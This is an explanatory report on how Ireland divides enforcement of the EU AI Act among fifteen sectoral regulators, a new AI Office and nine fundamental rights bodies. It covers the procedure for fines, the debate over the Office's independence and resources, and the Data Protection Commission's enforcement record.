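# The debate over Ireland's use of many regulators to enforce the EU AI Act

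## Who enforces the AI Act in Ireland

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, without needing to be written into national law. It bans a few practices and places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I), or if it has a listed use, such as recruitment (Annex III).

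Each EU member state enforces most of the AI Act itself and chooses which public bodies do so. The main exception is general-purpose AI models, which companies build into many different products. The European Commission supervises these models through its EU AI Office. Ireland chose fifteen existing public bodies and set up a new one, the AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann), to coordinate them. The government calls this a distributed model.

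### What the AI Act requires of each state

Article 70 requires each member state to establish or designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, as the law firm Matheson notes in *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight*. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market or in use, investigates breaches and seeks penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess high-risk products before sale.

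Euronews (2025) reported that a state with several market surveillance authorities must also name a single point of contact for the public, other member states and the EU institutions. Under Article 77, listed public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents about high-risk systems.

The AI Act does not require member states to set up a national AI office, so Ireland's AI Office is a policy choice. A state could give all the work to one existing regulator or divide it among twenty existing regulators.

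### From consultation to statute

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment ran a public consultation in 2024, and the government made decisions on 4 March and 22 July 2025. The government decided to use established sectoral regulators, with a central authority for coordination and some shared functions, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of the Irish parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026).

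The Minister for Enterprise, Peter Burke, put the first designations into law on 25 July 2025 through the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (S.I. 366 of 2025). The regulations covered the regulated products in Annex I, gave specific roles to the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission (DPC), and made the Minister the single point of contact. On 16 September the department announced the full list of fifteen authorities. Ireland was early, as only seven of the 27 member states had a single point of contact at that time, according to Euronews.

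Ireland needed a statute to give regulators the power to investigate and impose fines. The department published a General Scheme, the outline of the planned law, on 4 February 2026, and a parliamentary committee held hearings on it between February and May. The Bill was published on 19 June. The Dáil, the lower house, scheduled its first main debate for 24 June, and the day before that debate the committee had still not published its report. President Connolly signed the Bill on 21 July, 32 days after its publication.

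The resulting law is the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), "the Irish Act" below. Nearly all of it came into operation on 31 July, the day the department's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026) set for establishing the AI Office. The office's first chief executive is Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council, the doctors' regulator. The government named the chairwoman and board in early August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

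Some enforcement powers are not yet in place. The department's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brings into operation the list of authorities that can send cases to an adjudicator for a fine, except for the entries for the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and the DPC. The department's notice of the order gives no reason for leaving them out. The entry for the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) did come into operation, but according to the WRC's guidance, *WRC Role under EU AI Act*, further legislation will provide its supervision and enforcement powers. In *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), the department promised more legislation for autumn 2026, partly to take account of changes to the AI Act itself.

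The AI Office's own status has also been unsettled. The General Scheme would have made it a market surveillance authority, but the Bill dropped that. The law firm William Fry pointed out that the Bill made the Office the single point of contact, which Article 70(2) requires to be a market surveillance authority. After the President signed the Bill, Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* reported that the government intended to fix this by statutory instrument. S.I. 405, the department's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), designates further market surveillance authorities, but the department's summary does not name them.

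The authorities have more time before they must start the largest part of their job, enforcing the duties for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bans on certain practices already apply.

### The fifteen authorities and the nine rights bodies

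Irish Legal News' *Ireland designates AI Act enforcement bodies* lists the competent authorities, which fall into rough groups by field.

| Field | Competent authorities |
|---|---|
| Finance | Central Bank of Ireland |
| Media, communications and personal data | Coimisiún na Meán; Commission for Communications Regulation; Data Protection Commission |
| Consumers and work | Competition and Consumer Protection Commission; Health and Safety Authority; Workplace Relations Commission |
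| Health | Health Products Regulatory Authority; Health Service Executive |
| Energy and transport | Commission for Regulation of Utilities; Commission for Railway Regulation; National Transport Authority; Marine Survey Office |
| Government ministers | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment; Minister for Transport |

The division mostly follows what each body already does. According to Institute of Directors Ireland's *Ireland Publishes Blueprint for National AI Enforcement*, the Central Bank covers AI in regulated financial services and the Commission for Regulation of Utilities covers energy. Not all fifteen bodies are independent of government, since two are ministers and the Marine Survey Office is a unit of the Department of Transport.

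Four of the fifteen are also notifying authorities. The Minister for Enterprise covers seven of the twelve product categories in the first part of Annex I, including machinery, toys and lifts. The Minister for Transport and the Health Products Regulatory Authority cover two each, and the Commission for Communications Regulation covers radio equipment.

Section 53 of the Irish Act names nine fundamental rights bodies, and the Minister can add more:

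- An Coimisiún Toghcháin, the electoral commission
- Coimisiún na Meán
- the Data Protection Commission
- the Environmental Protection Agency
- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission
- the Ombudsman
- the Ombudsman for Children
- the Office of Ombudsman for the Defence Forces

Two of these, Coimisiún na Meán and the DPC, are also competent authorities, so 23 separate bodies, including the AI Office, have a formal role in the system.

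A rights body can request the documents that the AI Act obliges companies to keep on a high-risk system, but it cannot fine anyone under the Act. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken EU rights law, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. Under section 59, the authority must consider the request and reply with what it proposes to do. It must organise the test only if it has proposed that one is needed.

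### What the AI Office does

The Office's main functions are in section 9 of the Irish Act, with others scattered through later parts. It must:

- coordinate the competent authorities "to encourage consistent implementation" of the AI Act
- help them cooperate and share information, and support joint investigations
- help them get technical, legal and regulatory expertise in AI
- act as the single point of contact, in place of the Minister
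- keep a register of banned practices, serious incidents and certain high-risk systems
- run a forum in which the authorities exchange information
- promote AI innovation, AI literacy and public awareness, and advise the Minister on request

It may also set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can develop and test AI systems.

The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes the forum as something the Office "may" establish, but section 45 as enacted uses "shall", which makes it mandatory. The Office can encourage regulators, but section 9 does not let it order them to open, drop or hand over a case. Regulators can settle these matters themselves through written cooperation agreements, in which one can agree to hold off while another acts. The Office is independent by statute, though the Minister can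 direct it on government AI policy for some of its functions.

Since August the Office has been the public's point of contact for the AI Act. The WRC directs people to the Office's forms for queries and complaints under the Act, and the Data Protection Commission's *How do I report an issue* does the same for queries and reports.

### How a case proceeds

An employer might use software to infer its workers' emotions during phone calls. The AI Act bans this at work, with limited exceptions, and the WRC is responsible for enforcing the ban. The rest of this example assumes that the WRC has the powers its guidance describes as still to come.

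A worker complains by filling in the AI Office's form. The Office first assesses the complaint and can pass it to the WRC, which then assesses it too. The WRC may dismiss the complaint as frivolous or trivial, send it to another regulator, act on it or take no further action. The worker cannot win compensation this way. A personal claim, such as one for discrimination, goes through the WRC's ordinary employment procedures.

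The WRC's authorised officers can enter business premises, demand records and passwords, and acquire samples of a product under a cover identity. They need consent or a warrant to enter a home. An officer who reasonably suspects a banned practice can serve a prohibition notice, which can take effect on receipt. The employer can appeal to the District Court, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

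A fine takes longer:

1. The officer serves a notice of suspected non-compliance, with the grounds and the information behind it, and the employer can respond.
2. If the officer still considers that there was a breach, he or she can refer the matter to the AI Office with the WRC's consent. The Office assigns an adjudicator. The Office nominates adjudicators, the Minister appoints them and the authority in the case pays them a fixed daily rate.
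3. The employer has at least 30 working days to make written submissions. The adjudicator can demand records and, where the facts remain in dispute, hold an oral hearing. He or she then decides on the balance of probabilities whether there was a breach and, if so, sets the fine.
4. The WRC has 14 working days to adopt a finding of breach, or to decline it if not satisfied that a breach took place. It must adopt a finding that there was none.
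5. The employer has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If there is no appeal, the WRC must apply to the same court for confirmation.

An independent adjudicator decides the case. In the fourth step, a finding of breach returns to the regulator that brought the case, and the regulator can end the matter before it reaches a court. The regulator cannot overturn a finding in the employer's favour.

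If the employer appeals, the High Court can annul the decision for a serious and significant error, for smaller errors that add up to one, or for unfair procedure. If there is no appeal, the court accepts the adjudicator's findings of fact and must confirm the decision unless there is a fundamental and obvious error of law or the fine is manifestly too high. No fine takes effect until the court confirms it. The AI Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Ireland caps fines on public bodies at €1 million.

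The statute lists eleven authorities for this procedure, including the two whose entries are not yet in operation. The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) have their own procedures. The Central Bank uses the inquiry and sanctions system in the Central Bank Act 1942, and can impose the AI Act's fines in addition to its existing sanctions.

The CCPC decides its own cases. One of its officers investigates and writes a report, which cannot recommend a fine. An odd number of commission members, at least three, then decides the case, and a member who ordered the investigation cannot sit. The company can appeal to the Circuit Court if the fine is €75,000 or less and to the High Court if it is more. If the company does not appeal, the CCPC must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the decision. The list of breaches covered by this procedure omits Article 5 of the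 AI Act, which contains the banned practices, even though the same part of the Irish Act sets a maximum fine for breaching Article 5.

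## The arguments for and against dividing enforcement

The government's main argument for the distributed model is that sectoral regulators already know their fields. According to Lynch and Davis, ministers proposed to use this expertise when they approved the model in March 2025. For example, a bank would explain its credit-scoring software to the Central Bank, which already supervises the bank.

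Regulators have since added detail to this argument. At a Dublin conference in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026), Trevor Fitzpatrick of the Central Bank described European work to identify which of financial firms' existing duties, such as those on cyber security, might already satisfy the AI Act. Where they do, a bank could submit its evidence once, to one supervisor. A separate AI regulator would have to learn the banking rules or ask for the evidence again. Dale Sunderland of the DPC said that regulating AI was not new to Ireland, since the DPC had engaged with 180 AI products and services over four years.

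The AI Act itself encourages some division of enforcement. Article 74 makes the existing financial supervisor the default authority for AI in financial services, and many regulated products already have a market surveillance authority. The dispute in Ireland is mostly about the banned practices and the Annex III uses, such as recruitment, where a state may have no such existing authority.

The government has published little to show that its model would work better than the alternatives. In June 2026 Lynch and Davis could find no published regulatory impact analysis for the Bill. They had also planned to compare Ireland's structure with those of other member states, but did not have time to do so in detail.

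### What respondents proposed in 2024

The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* contains submissions from 62 respondents, including technology companies, trade unions, regulators and private individuals. The department first asked what it should consider when choosing the authorities.

Brightbeam, an AI consultancy based in Waterford, wanted one central authority to supervise and enforce the AI Act in every sector, so that the rules would apply uniformly. It also wanted the authority to be easy for small companies and start-ups to deal with. Brightbeam accepted that pharmaceuticals and healthcare need tailored treatment. The authority would learn about each sector from business groups such as Ibec, the employers' body, and from representatives of industries such as medical technology.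 A weakness of this arrangement is that the regulator would rely on the companies it supervises to explain the risks of their own products.

The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, which represents US companies there, saw drawbacks to both approaches. A central authority might have less sectoral expertise and take considerable time and resources to establish. A decentralised system would have the expertise but need more coordination and legal clarity. The Chamber suggested considering a "hub-and-spoke" compromise, in which a single market surveillance authority would enforce the Act and consult sectoral bodies for their expertise.

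Ireland's final arrangement also has a hub and spokes, but the enforcement powers are in the spokes.

Whatever the enforcement structure, the Chamber also wanted regulators to avoid sending companies duplicate requests for information, and it suggested giving all regulators statutory duties on competitiveness, growth and innovation.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), an independent human rights organisation, wanted to divide some of the work and centralise the rest. ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024) proposed this structure:

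- Existing market surveillance authorities would cover the regulated products in Annex I.
- A central body, such as the DPC, would enforce the bans and most of Annex III.
- Within Annex III, existing authorities would keep any sector that already had one. The Central Bank or the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman could cover financial services.

The central body would also employ technical experts to help the other authorities. ICCL suggested the DPC for this role even though it thought Ireland had been slow to enforce data protection law. It wanted separate staff for regulatory sandboxes, so that helping companies test products would not take people away from enforcement. It also proposed an advisory forum of civil society groups, trade unions and people often affected by AI, such as teachers and actors.

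The government adopted much of this. Product regulators cover their own products, the Central Bank covers finance, and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) and the DPC are both fundamental rights bodies, as ICCL had asked. The Irish Act also gives authorities a legal basis for sharing information.

Ireland's system has no central enforcer for the AI Act's bans or for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The forum it creates is for competent authorities and makes no provision for unions or civil society. Seven of the nine rights bodies, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), have no right to a seat because they are not competent authorities. A market surveillance authority can still sign a separate cooperation agreement with any of them.

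### A recruitment tool as a test case

Critics of a distributed model worry about fragmentation. Institute of Directors Ireland warns that a company working in several sectors may face several authorities, each with its own culture and approach. A single product can also fall under several authorities.

An employer might use software to rank job applicants' CVs. A woman who does not get an interview suspects that the software marks down people with career gaps. Recruitment is a listed use in Annex III, so the tool would normally be high-risk. At least three Irish bodies could take an interest:

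- **The Workplace Relations Commission (WRC)** is the natural lead under the AI Act, because employment is its field. It could check whether the software company and the employer had met their high-risk duties. It would also handle her own discrimination claim, under a separate procedure.
- **The DPC** could investigate how the tool uses applicants' personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.
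- **IHREC** could request the tool's documentation and ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

A fourth body, the EU AI Office, might have a role if the same company made both the tool and the general-purpose model it runs on. If the employer were a bank, the Central Bank would supervise the firm, but its role under the AI Act covers financial services, not hiring.

Until December 2027, the WRC has no high-risk duties to enforce against the tool and IHREC may have few documents to request, but the DPC can already act under the GDPR.

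#### Who would take the case

The applicant can complain through the AI Office, as in the emotion-recognition example, or directly to a market surveillance authority. The Office must tell her in writing when it passes on her complaint, but section 61 of the Irish Act does not require a regulator to tell her when it passes one on. The section also sets no deadline for the Office or the regulator to assess a complaint.

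Suppose the WRC and the DPC both want to investigate, and the employer complains of having to answer the same questions twice. A cooperation agreement under section 63 could settle who goes first, but it has three limits:

1. The regulators do not have to sign one.
2. The section covers only their work on the AI Act, so it does not provide for the DPC to pause a GDPR investigation. That is the likeliest overlap in this case.
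3. If a regulator breaks the agreement, its actions remain valid. The employer could not defeat a second investigation just by showing that the regulator had agreed to wait.

The AI Office can support a joint investigation, but it cannot decide which regulator leads. It has the most influence over which regulator receives a complaint first, but that regulator can send the complaint elsewhere. The Irish Act also has no formal solution for cases where each regulator thinks the case belongs to the other.

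The Minister could try to change this without a new statute. Section 10 lets the Minister give the Office extra functions connected with its existing ones, by an order that either house of parliament can annul. A power to settle disputes between regulators might qualify, although a regulator could argue that deciding disputes goes well beyond coordination.

#### The government's reply

Jean Carberry of the Department of Enterprise told the May conference that the AI Office would make enforcement coherent and give the authorities a shared source of interpretation. She added that the Commission had designed the AI Act's main rules to cover fewer than 10% of AI uses, which would limit how often regulators overlap. John Evans of Coimisiún na Meán said that coordination could build on the existing Digital Regulators Group and on agreements between pairs of regulators.

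The Irish Act also requires market surveillance authorities to send the Office their annual reports to the Commission and copies of serious incident notifications. The Office would therefore have a fair chance of noticing if the WRC and the Health Service Executive (HSE) began to interpret the same duty differently.

These are good answers to the risk of inconsistent interpretation. They are weaker on disputes, because they rely on regulators being willing to agree.

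A central regulator would not remove all the overlap either. Applied to the recruitment tool, the four designs come out like this:

| Design | Lead under the AI Act | What would stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Irish Act | WRC, as the natural lead | Data protection, with the DPC |
| Brightbeam | A central authority | Data protection, with the DPC; discrimination claims, with the WRC |
| American Chamber | One authority, consulting sectoral bodies | Data protection, with the DPC; discrimination claims, with the WRC |
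| ICCL | A central body such as the DPC, working with the employment regulator | Discrimination claims, with the WRC |

Only ICCL's design could let one regulator enforce both the AI Act and data protection law in recruitment, and only if the central body were the DPC. The drawback is that the DPC would then have to get its knowledge of employment from the WRC. For recruitment, the choice therefore depends partly on whether separating AI enforcement from data protection causes more trouble than separating it from employment.

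### The independence of the AI Office

In October 2025 the government still planned to keep the AI Office inside the Department of Enterprise. ICCL told parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the Office should be an independent body with a dedicated budget and a commissioner, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025). RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government* reported that ICCL also wanted the Office to have its own technical experts, and compared the proposed body to the DPC.

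IHREC's chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, warned the same committee of a "self-interested, anti-regulation discourse" that would sacrifice rights for profit (The Irish Times, *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears*, 2025).

The committee's first interim report, in December, supported an independent Office with enough resources and technical experts. According to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*, one reason was to avoid conflicts of interest between the State's own use of AI and its support for AI regulators. The HSE could face such a conflict because it runs Ireland's public health service and is also due to supervise certain high-risk AI in that service, including emergency triage systems. An independent AI Office would not remove that conflict, because the HSE would still be the enforcer.

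The General Scheme of February 2026 met ICCL's central demand by making the Office a statutory independent body, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI Office will be statutory independent body* (2026) reported. IHREC welcomed the Scheme but warned in its *Observations on the General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill* that the drive to keep Ireland competitive and attractive to technology companies could weaken the protection of rights.

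In May IHREC took a harder line before the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, objecting that the Office would be subject to ministerial and executive control (*Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*, 2026). It argued that this was inconsistent with "both the letter and spirit" of the AI Act, which requires national competent authorities to be independent and unbiased.

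The Minister for Enterprise, Peter Burke, answered for the government when he published the Bill in June, saying the law would create a "strong, independent institution". The text the Oireachtas passed gives some support to both sides.

#### Ministerial directions

Section 9(5) makes the Office independent in its functions, but "subject to this Act". Section 11 lets the Minister direct the Office in writing to comply with government policies on AI. The Office must obey, and the Minister must lay a copy of the direction before both houses of parliament.

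Directions cannot concern the functions closest to enforcement: adjudication, fines, and the Office's work in coordinating regulators, helping them cooperate and share information, and giving them access to expertise.

The Minister can still give directions on how the Office promotes AI innovation. IHREC's worry about competitiveness is strongest here, because the same small body has to promote AI and help regulators police it. The exclusions also don't mention the initial assessment of complaints. A direction must concern government policy, so the Minister would find it hard to use one to block a single complaint, but might be able to set a general policy on handling complaints.

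In all its functions, including coordination, the Office must also "have regard to" the policies and objectives of the government and of any minister. This is weaker than a duty to obey, but it applies even to functions that cannot be subject to directions.

#### Appointments, removals and money

The Minister has more control over who runs the Office than over what it does in a particular case.

| Post | Appointment | Removal |
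|---|---|---|
| Board member | By the Minister. The Minister chose the first board directly; later members come from names recommended by the Public Appointments Service | By the Minister, including where "necessary for the effective and efficient performance" of the board's oversight |
| Chief executive | By the board, with the Minister's consent. The Minister could choose the first one directly | By the board, after considering the Minister's views |
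| Adjudicator | By the Minister, from people the Office nominates. The Minister can refuse a nominee only for failing the set criteria or lacking independence | By the government, for ill health, serious misconduct, three months of not doing the job or a serious conflict of interest |

The Minister can reappoint board members without a new selection process, provided they serve no more than eight years in total. A member of the first board could therefore serve eight years without going through the Public Appointments Service.

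If the Minister proposes to remove a board member, the member gets written reasons and at least 30 working days to respond, and the Minister must consider the board's views. But the Minister makes the decision, and effective performance is a broad ground for removal. If the board removes the chief executive, the Minister must lay the reasons before parliament, but section 19 does not require this for board members.

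Adjudicators have better protection. The grounds for removing them are narrower, and the government as a whole makes the decision. All of them receive the same daily rate, so a regulator cannot reward an adjudicator who rules in its favour with higher pay. However, the Minister sets the length of each adjudicator's term, and section 117 sets no minimum.

The Office also depends on the Minister for money and staff. The Minister decides how much money to advance to the Office each year and must approve its staff numbers, in both cases with the consent of the Minister for Public Expenditure. This falls short of what the AI committee wanted. According to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms*, the committee called for a standalone agency with its own budget in its second interim report on 9 June.

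IHREC is therefore right that ministers have considerable control over the Office. The effect on individual cases should be limited for now, because the Office does not investigate companies or decide whether to fine them. If it gained the power to settle disputes between regulators, as critics of fragmentation want, ministerial control would affect cases more, and the Office would need stronger protection from the Minister.

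#### What changed between the General Scheme and the Act

The ministerial appointments were carried over from the General Scheme, which already had a seven-member board chosen by the Minister. The Minister did gain power over sandboxes. Lynch and Davis note that the Scheme had the Office issue guidelines and procedures, while the Bill let the Minister make regulations. The Bill also dropped a provision giving small companies priority access to sandboxes, which the AI Act requires. Both changes remained in the Irish Act.

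IHREC also wanted a compulsory national register of the AI systems that public bodies use, and ICCL had asked for a public register of their algorithmic systems. But the only high-risk systems that the Act's register routinely lists are those in critical infrastructure, so a system for assessing welfare claims would not appear unless something went wrong.

Another change affects IHREC's legal argument. RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* noted that the Office would have been a market surveillance authority under the Scheme. The AI Act's independence rule for competent authorities would therefore have bound it directly. If the government restores that status by statutory instrument, IHREC's objection will apply to the Office too. The same rule already raises a question about the independence of the two ministers who are competent authorities.

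## Resources, the Data Protection Commission and large technology firms

Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires each state to give its competent authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". It sets no minimum budget or headcount but, as Lynch and Davis explain, the authorities need enough "permanently available" staff who understand AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Few individuals know all of this, so an authority needs a team. Article 70(6) also requires each state to report to the European Commission every two years on whether its authorities have adequate resources.

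According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, Ireland's AI Office will give the other competent authorities central access to technical experts "as required". Lynch and Davis suggest that the government may have intended this function to satisfy Article 70(3).

Sharing experts makes sense for a body like the Commission for Railway Regulation, which may see too few AI cases to keep a machine-learning specialist busy. It suits the Workplace Relations Commission less well, because recruitment and the management of workers are high-risk uses and could produce a steady flow of complaints. The Office's experts can be "permanently available" to fifteen authorities only if there are enough of them to handle several cases at once.

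### The AI Office's budget

Ireland's 2026 budget allocated €1.4 million to establish the Office, according to eolas Magazine's *Technology and innovation report*. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Budget 2026* (2025) lists the Office among the priorities that would be funded by a €25.5 million increase in the department's current funding. The department was also due to receive €4.7 million, more than three times the Office's allocation, to support Ireland's six-month presidency of the Council of the EU.

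The Office opened on 31 July, so the €1.4 million had to pay for setting it up and for five months of operation, and is not a guide to a normal year's costs. It still suggests a small organisation. If a technical specialist cost €100,000 a year in salary and overheads, €1.4 million would pay for fourteen of them for a year, fewer than one per competent authority, with nothing left for managers, lawyers or premises.

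The 2027 budget, announced on 6 October 2026, gives the Office more money. *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption* (Kitson, 2026) describes this as funding to promote AI literacy and adoption, but does not give the amount. The budget also allocates €150 million from the National Training Fund to AI skills. A year earlier, the department had described the Office's purpose as driving AI adoption and "proportionate regulation". Neither description mentions technical support for regulators, the part of the Office's work that Article 70(3) makes most urgent.

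The Office can hire consultants and advisers under section 35 of the Oireachtas statute. ICCL had proposed a similar arrangement in 2024, with a pool of independent technical, legal and fundamental rights experts whom regulators could call on for difficult cases. It wanted the State to choose them transparently and exclude anyone with a real or perceived conflict of interest with the companies under supervision. The exclusion matters because many of the people who know these systems best work for the companies that build them.

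ICCL also wanted permanent technical staff at the centre. It argued that money alone would not be enough, and that market surveillance authorities also needed an "investigative and sceptical" culture. It said a soft-touch regulator would neither promote responsible AI nor protect people from harm. The Office's chief executive, Paul Byrne, has worked at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities and holds a professional diploma in AI. The Office's technical expertise will depend mainly on the people he can afford to hire.

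### The rights bodies

The government's promise of shared expertise and the standard in Article 70(3) apply only to competent authorities. Seven of the nine fundamental rights bodies are not competent authorities, so neither applies to them.

The Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO), which investigates complaints about how public bodies treat children, is one of the seven. OCO's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) explains what using its new powers would involve. OCO could request documents including descriptions of a system's architecture and training data, risk assessments and records of conformity checks. It would need to understand them well enough to notice what was missing, since gaps are its grounds for requesting a test. It would also need lawyers to draft the requests and staff to deal with regulators in every sector where AI affects children.

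An ombudsman without this expertise could have a legal right to see the evidence of discrimination in a school admissions system and still not recognise it.

OCO therefore asked for more funding, access to the AI Office's experts, a support programme run by the AI Office and a place in the cooperation forum. IHREC told parliament in May 2026 that the proposed oversight system was "inadequately resourced" and asked for proper funding for all nine rights bodies. Parliament's AI committee had already gone further in December 2025, calling for multi-year funding reserved for the bodies, according to William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*.

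The opposition party Sinn Féin made a similar demand in the Dáil. In *AI Bill must protect workers and rights*, Conway-Walsh said the AI Office needed enough authority and capacity to support rights bodies as well as regulators. But the Irish Act kept the narrower arrangement, which requires the Office to help only competent authorities with expertise, so it can decline a rights body's request for help.

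### The DPC's two roles under the AI Act

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is both a market surveillance authority and a fundamental rights body. Its enforcement role comes from Article 74(8), which requires a state to have its data protection authority, or a body with equivalent independence, supervise high-risk AI systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and elections, including biometric systems in those fields. The DPC will therefore mostly supervise the State under this article, along with the companies that sell to it.

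If the Irish police bought software to assess the reliability of evidence, the DPC would check whether the supplier and the police had met their duties under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It would also apply data protection law to the personal data in the system. If IHREC found the supplier's documents inadequate and wanted the system tested, it would ask the DPC.

In recruitment, the DPC acts only as a rights body. It could request the documents for a CV-ranking tool, but could fine the company only under the GDPR, not the AI Act.

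Ireland's partial opt-out from EU police cooperation limits what the DPC can enforce. Under Recital 40 of the AI Act, some of the Act's restrictions on police AI, including the ban on most real-time facial recognition in public places, do not bind Ireland where it has opted out of the related EU rules. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI apply to the Irish police, but only from December 2027. The DPC's extra work will grow sharply then, on top of its existing job of supervising some of the world's largest technology companies for the whole EU.

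### The DPC's enforcement record

In its 2024 submission, ICCL said that Ireland was "losing credibility as the EU's major tech regulator" because of its "lethargic" enforcement of the GDPR. The length of some major cases supports this:

- **LinkedIn:** a French digital rights group complained in 2018 about the company's use of personal data for advertising. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, about six years later.
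- **TikTok:** the DPC opened an inquiry in September 2021 into transfers of Europeans' data to China. It announced a €530 million fine in May 2025.
- **Meta:** the DPC fined the company €1.2 billion in May 2023 over data transfers to the United States, the largest GDPR fine up to that time. The DPC had not proposed a fine. Other countries' regulators objected to its draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, required one.

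The size of these fines makes it hard to argue that the DPC simply protects technology companies. However, the largest fine, against Meta, came from pressure by other regulators.

In describing its work, the DPC puts more weight on changing products before or soon after release. The 180 AI products and services that Dale Sunderland mentioned in May are examples of this. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the DPC asked it to. That August the DPC went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice.

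ICCL's criticism is therefore stronger on formal inquiries than on urgent intervention. The AI Act system could repeat this pattern, because a prohibition notice can stop a banned practice quickly, while a fine has to pass through an adjudicator, the regulator and the High Court.

### Attracting companies and supervising them

IHREC worries that Ireland's wish to attract technology companies could weaken the protection of rights, both in the General Scheme and more widely. In IHREC's *AI poses threats to privacy, dignity, and equality if not properly regulated*, Chief Commissioner Liam Herrick argued that policy must rest on rights and equality as well as competitiveness. Before the enterprise committee's hearing in May, he said Ireland had to choose between a system that protects people's rights and one that "prioritises speed and industry interests over accountability".

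The government sees less of a conflict. In the June debate, the junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, said the Bill would help build the public trust that businesses need to invest, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill*. She argued that robust enforcement would strengthen Ireland's position as a "digital regulatory hub".

The AI committee made a similar argument about the GDPR, concluding, according to William Fry, that clear and effective data protection rules had benefited people without deterring investment. But if ICCL is right that Ireland enforced the GDPR slowly, companies may have kept investing partly for that reason, and their decisions would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a stricter regulator.

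Witnesses from Research Ireland, the state research funder, also told the committee that companies that want to operate in Europe will follow European standards instead of making separate products for different places. This is a good answer to the fear that EU rules will drive companies away, but it doesn't address competition between member states, which all have the same rules but may enforce them differently. A company gains from choosing a lenient state only if that state's regulator controls the case, and the AI Act differs from the GDPR on this point.

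### Whether Ireland leads

Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Many large technology companies have that establishment in Ireland, so the DPC leads cases that affect people across Europe. Other regulators can object to its draft decisions, as they did in the Meta case, but they usually have to wait for a draft.

The AI Act has no equivalent lead regulator. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority in any state can act on a risky AI system on its own market:

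1. The authority evaluates the system if it has sufficient reason to think that it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the AI Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days.
2. The company must make the correction everywhere in the EU that it supplies the system. If it fails to act in time, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other states.
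3. The other states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other states must restrict the system too.
4. If there is an objection, the Commission decides under Article 81. It has six months from the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice, and its decision applies across the EU.

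A French authority could therefore start a case against a company in Dublin without waiting for an Irish regulator. Ireland could object to a French ban but could not block it alone. The French authority might still want Irish help to inspect offices or get records, so a slow Irish regulator could delay the case.

The AI Act also gives much of the work on the largest AI companies to the European Commission rather than national authorities. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Smyth has described Ireland as home to many of the leading providers, but Irish regulators do not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

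Article 75, as adopted in 2024, also gives the EU AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model. This covers a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but a recruitment tool that a software firm builds on another company's model stays with national authorities. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because the model's maker withholds information, it can ask the EU AI Office to obtain that information.

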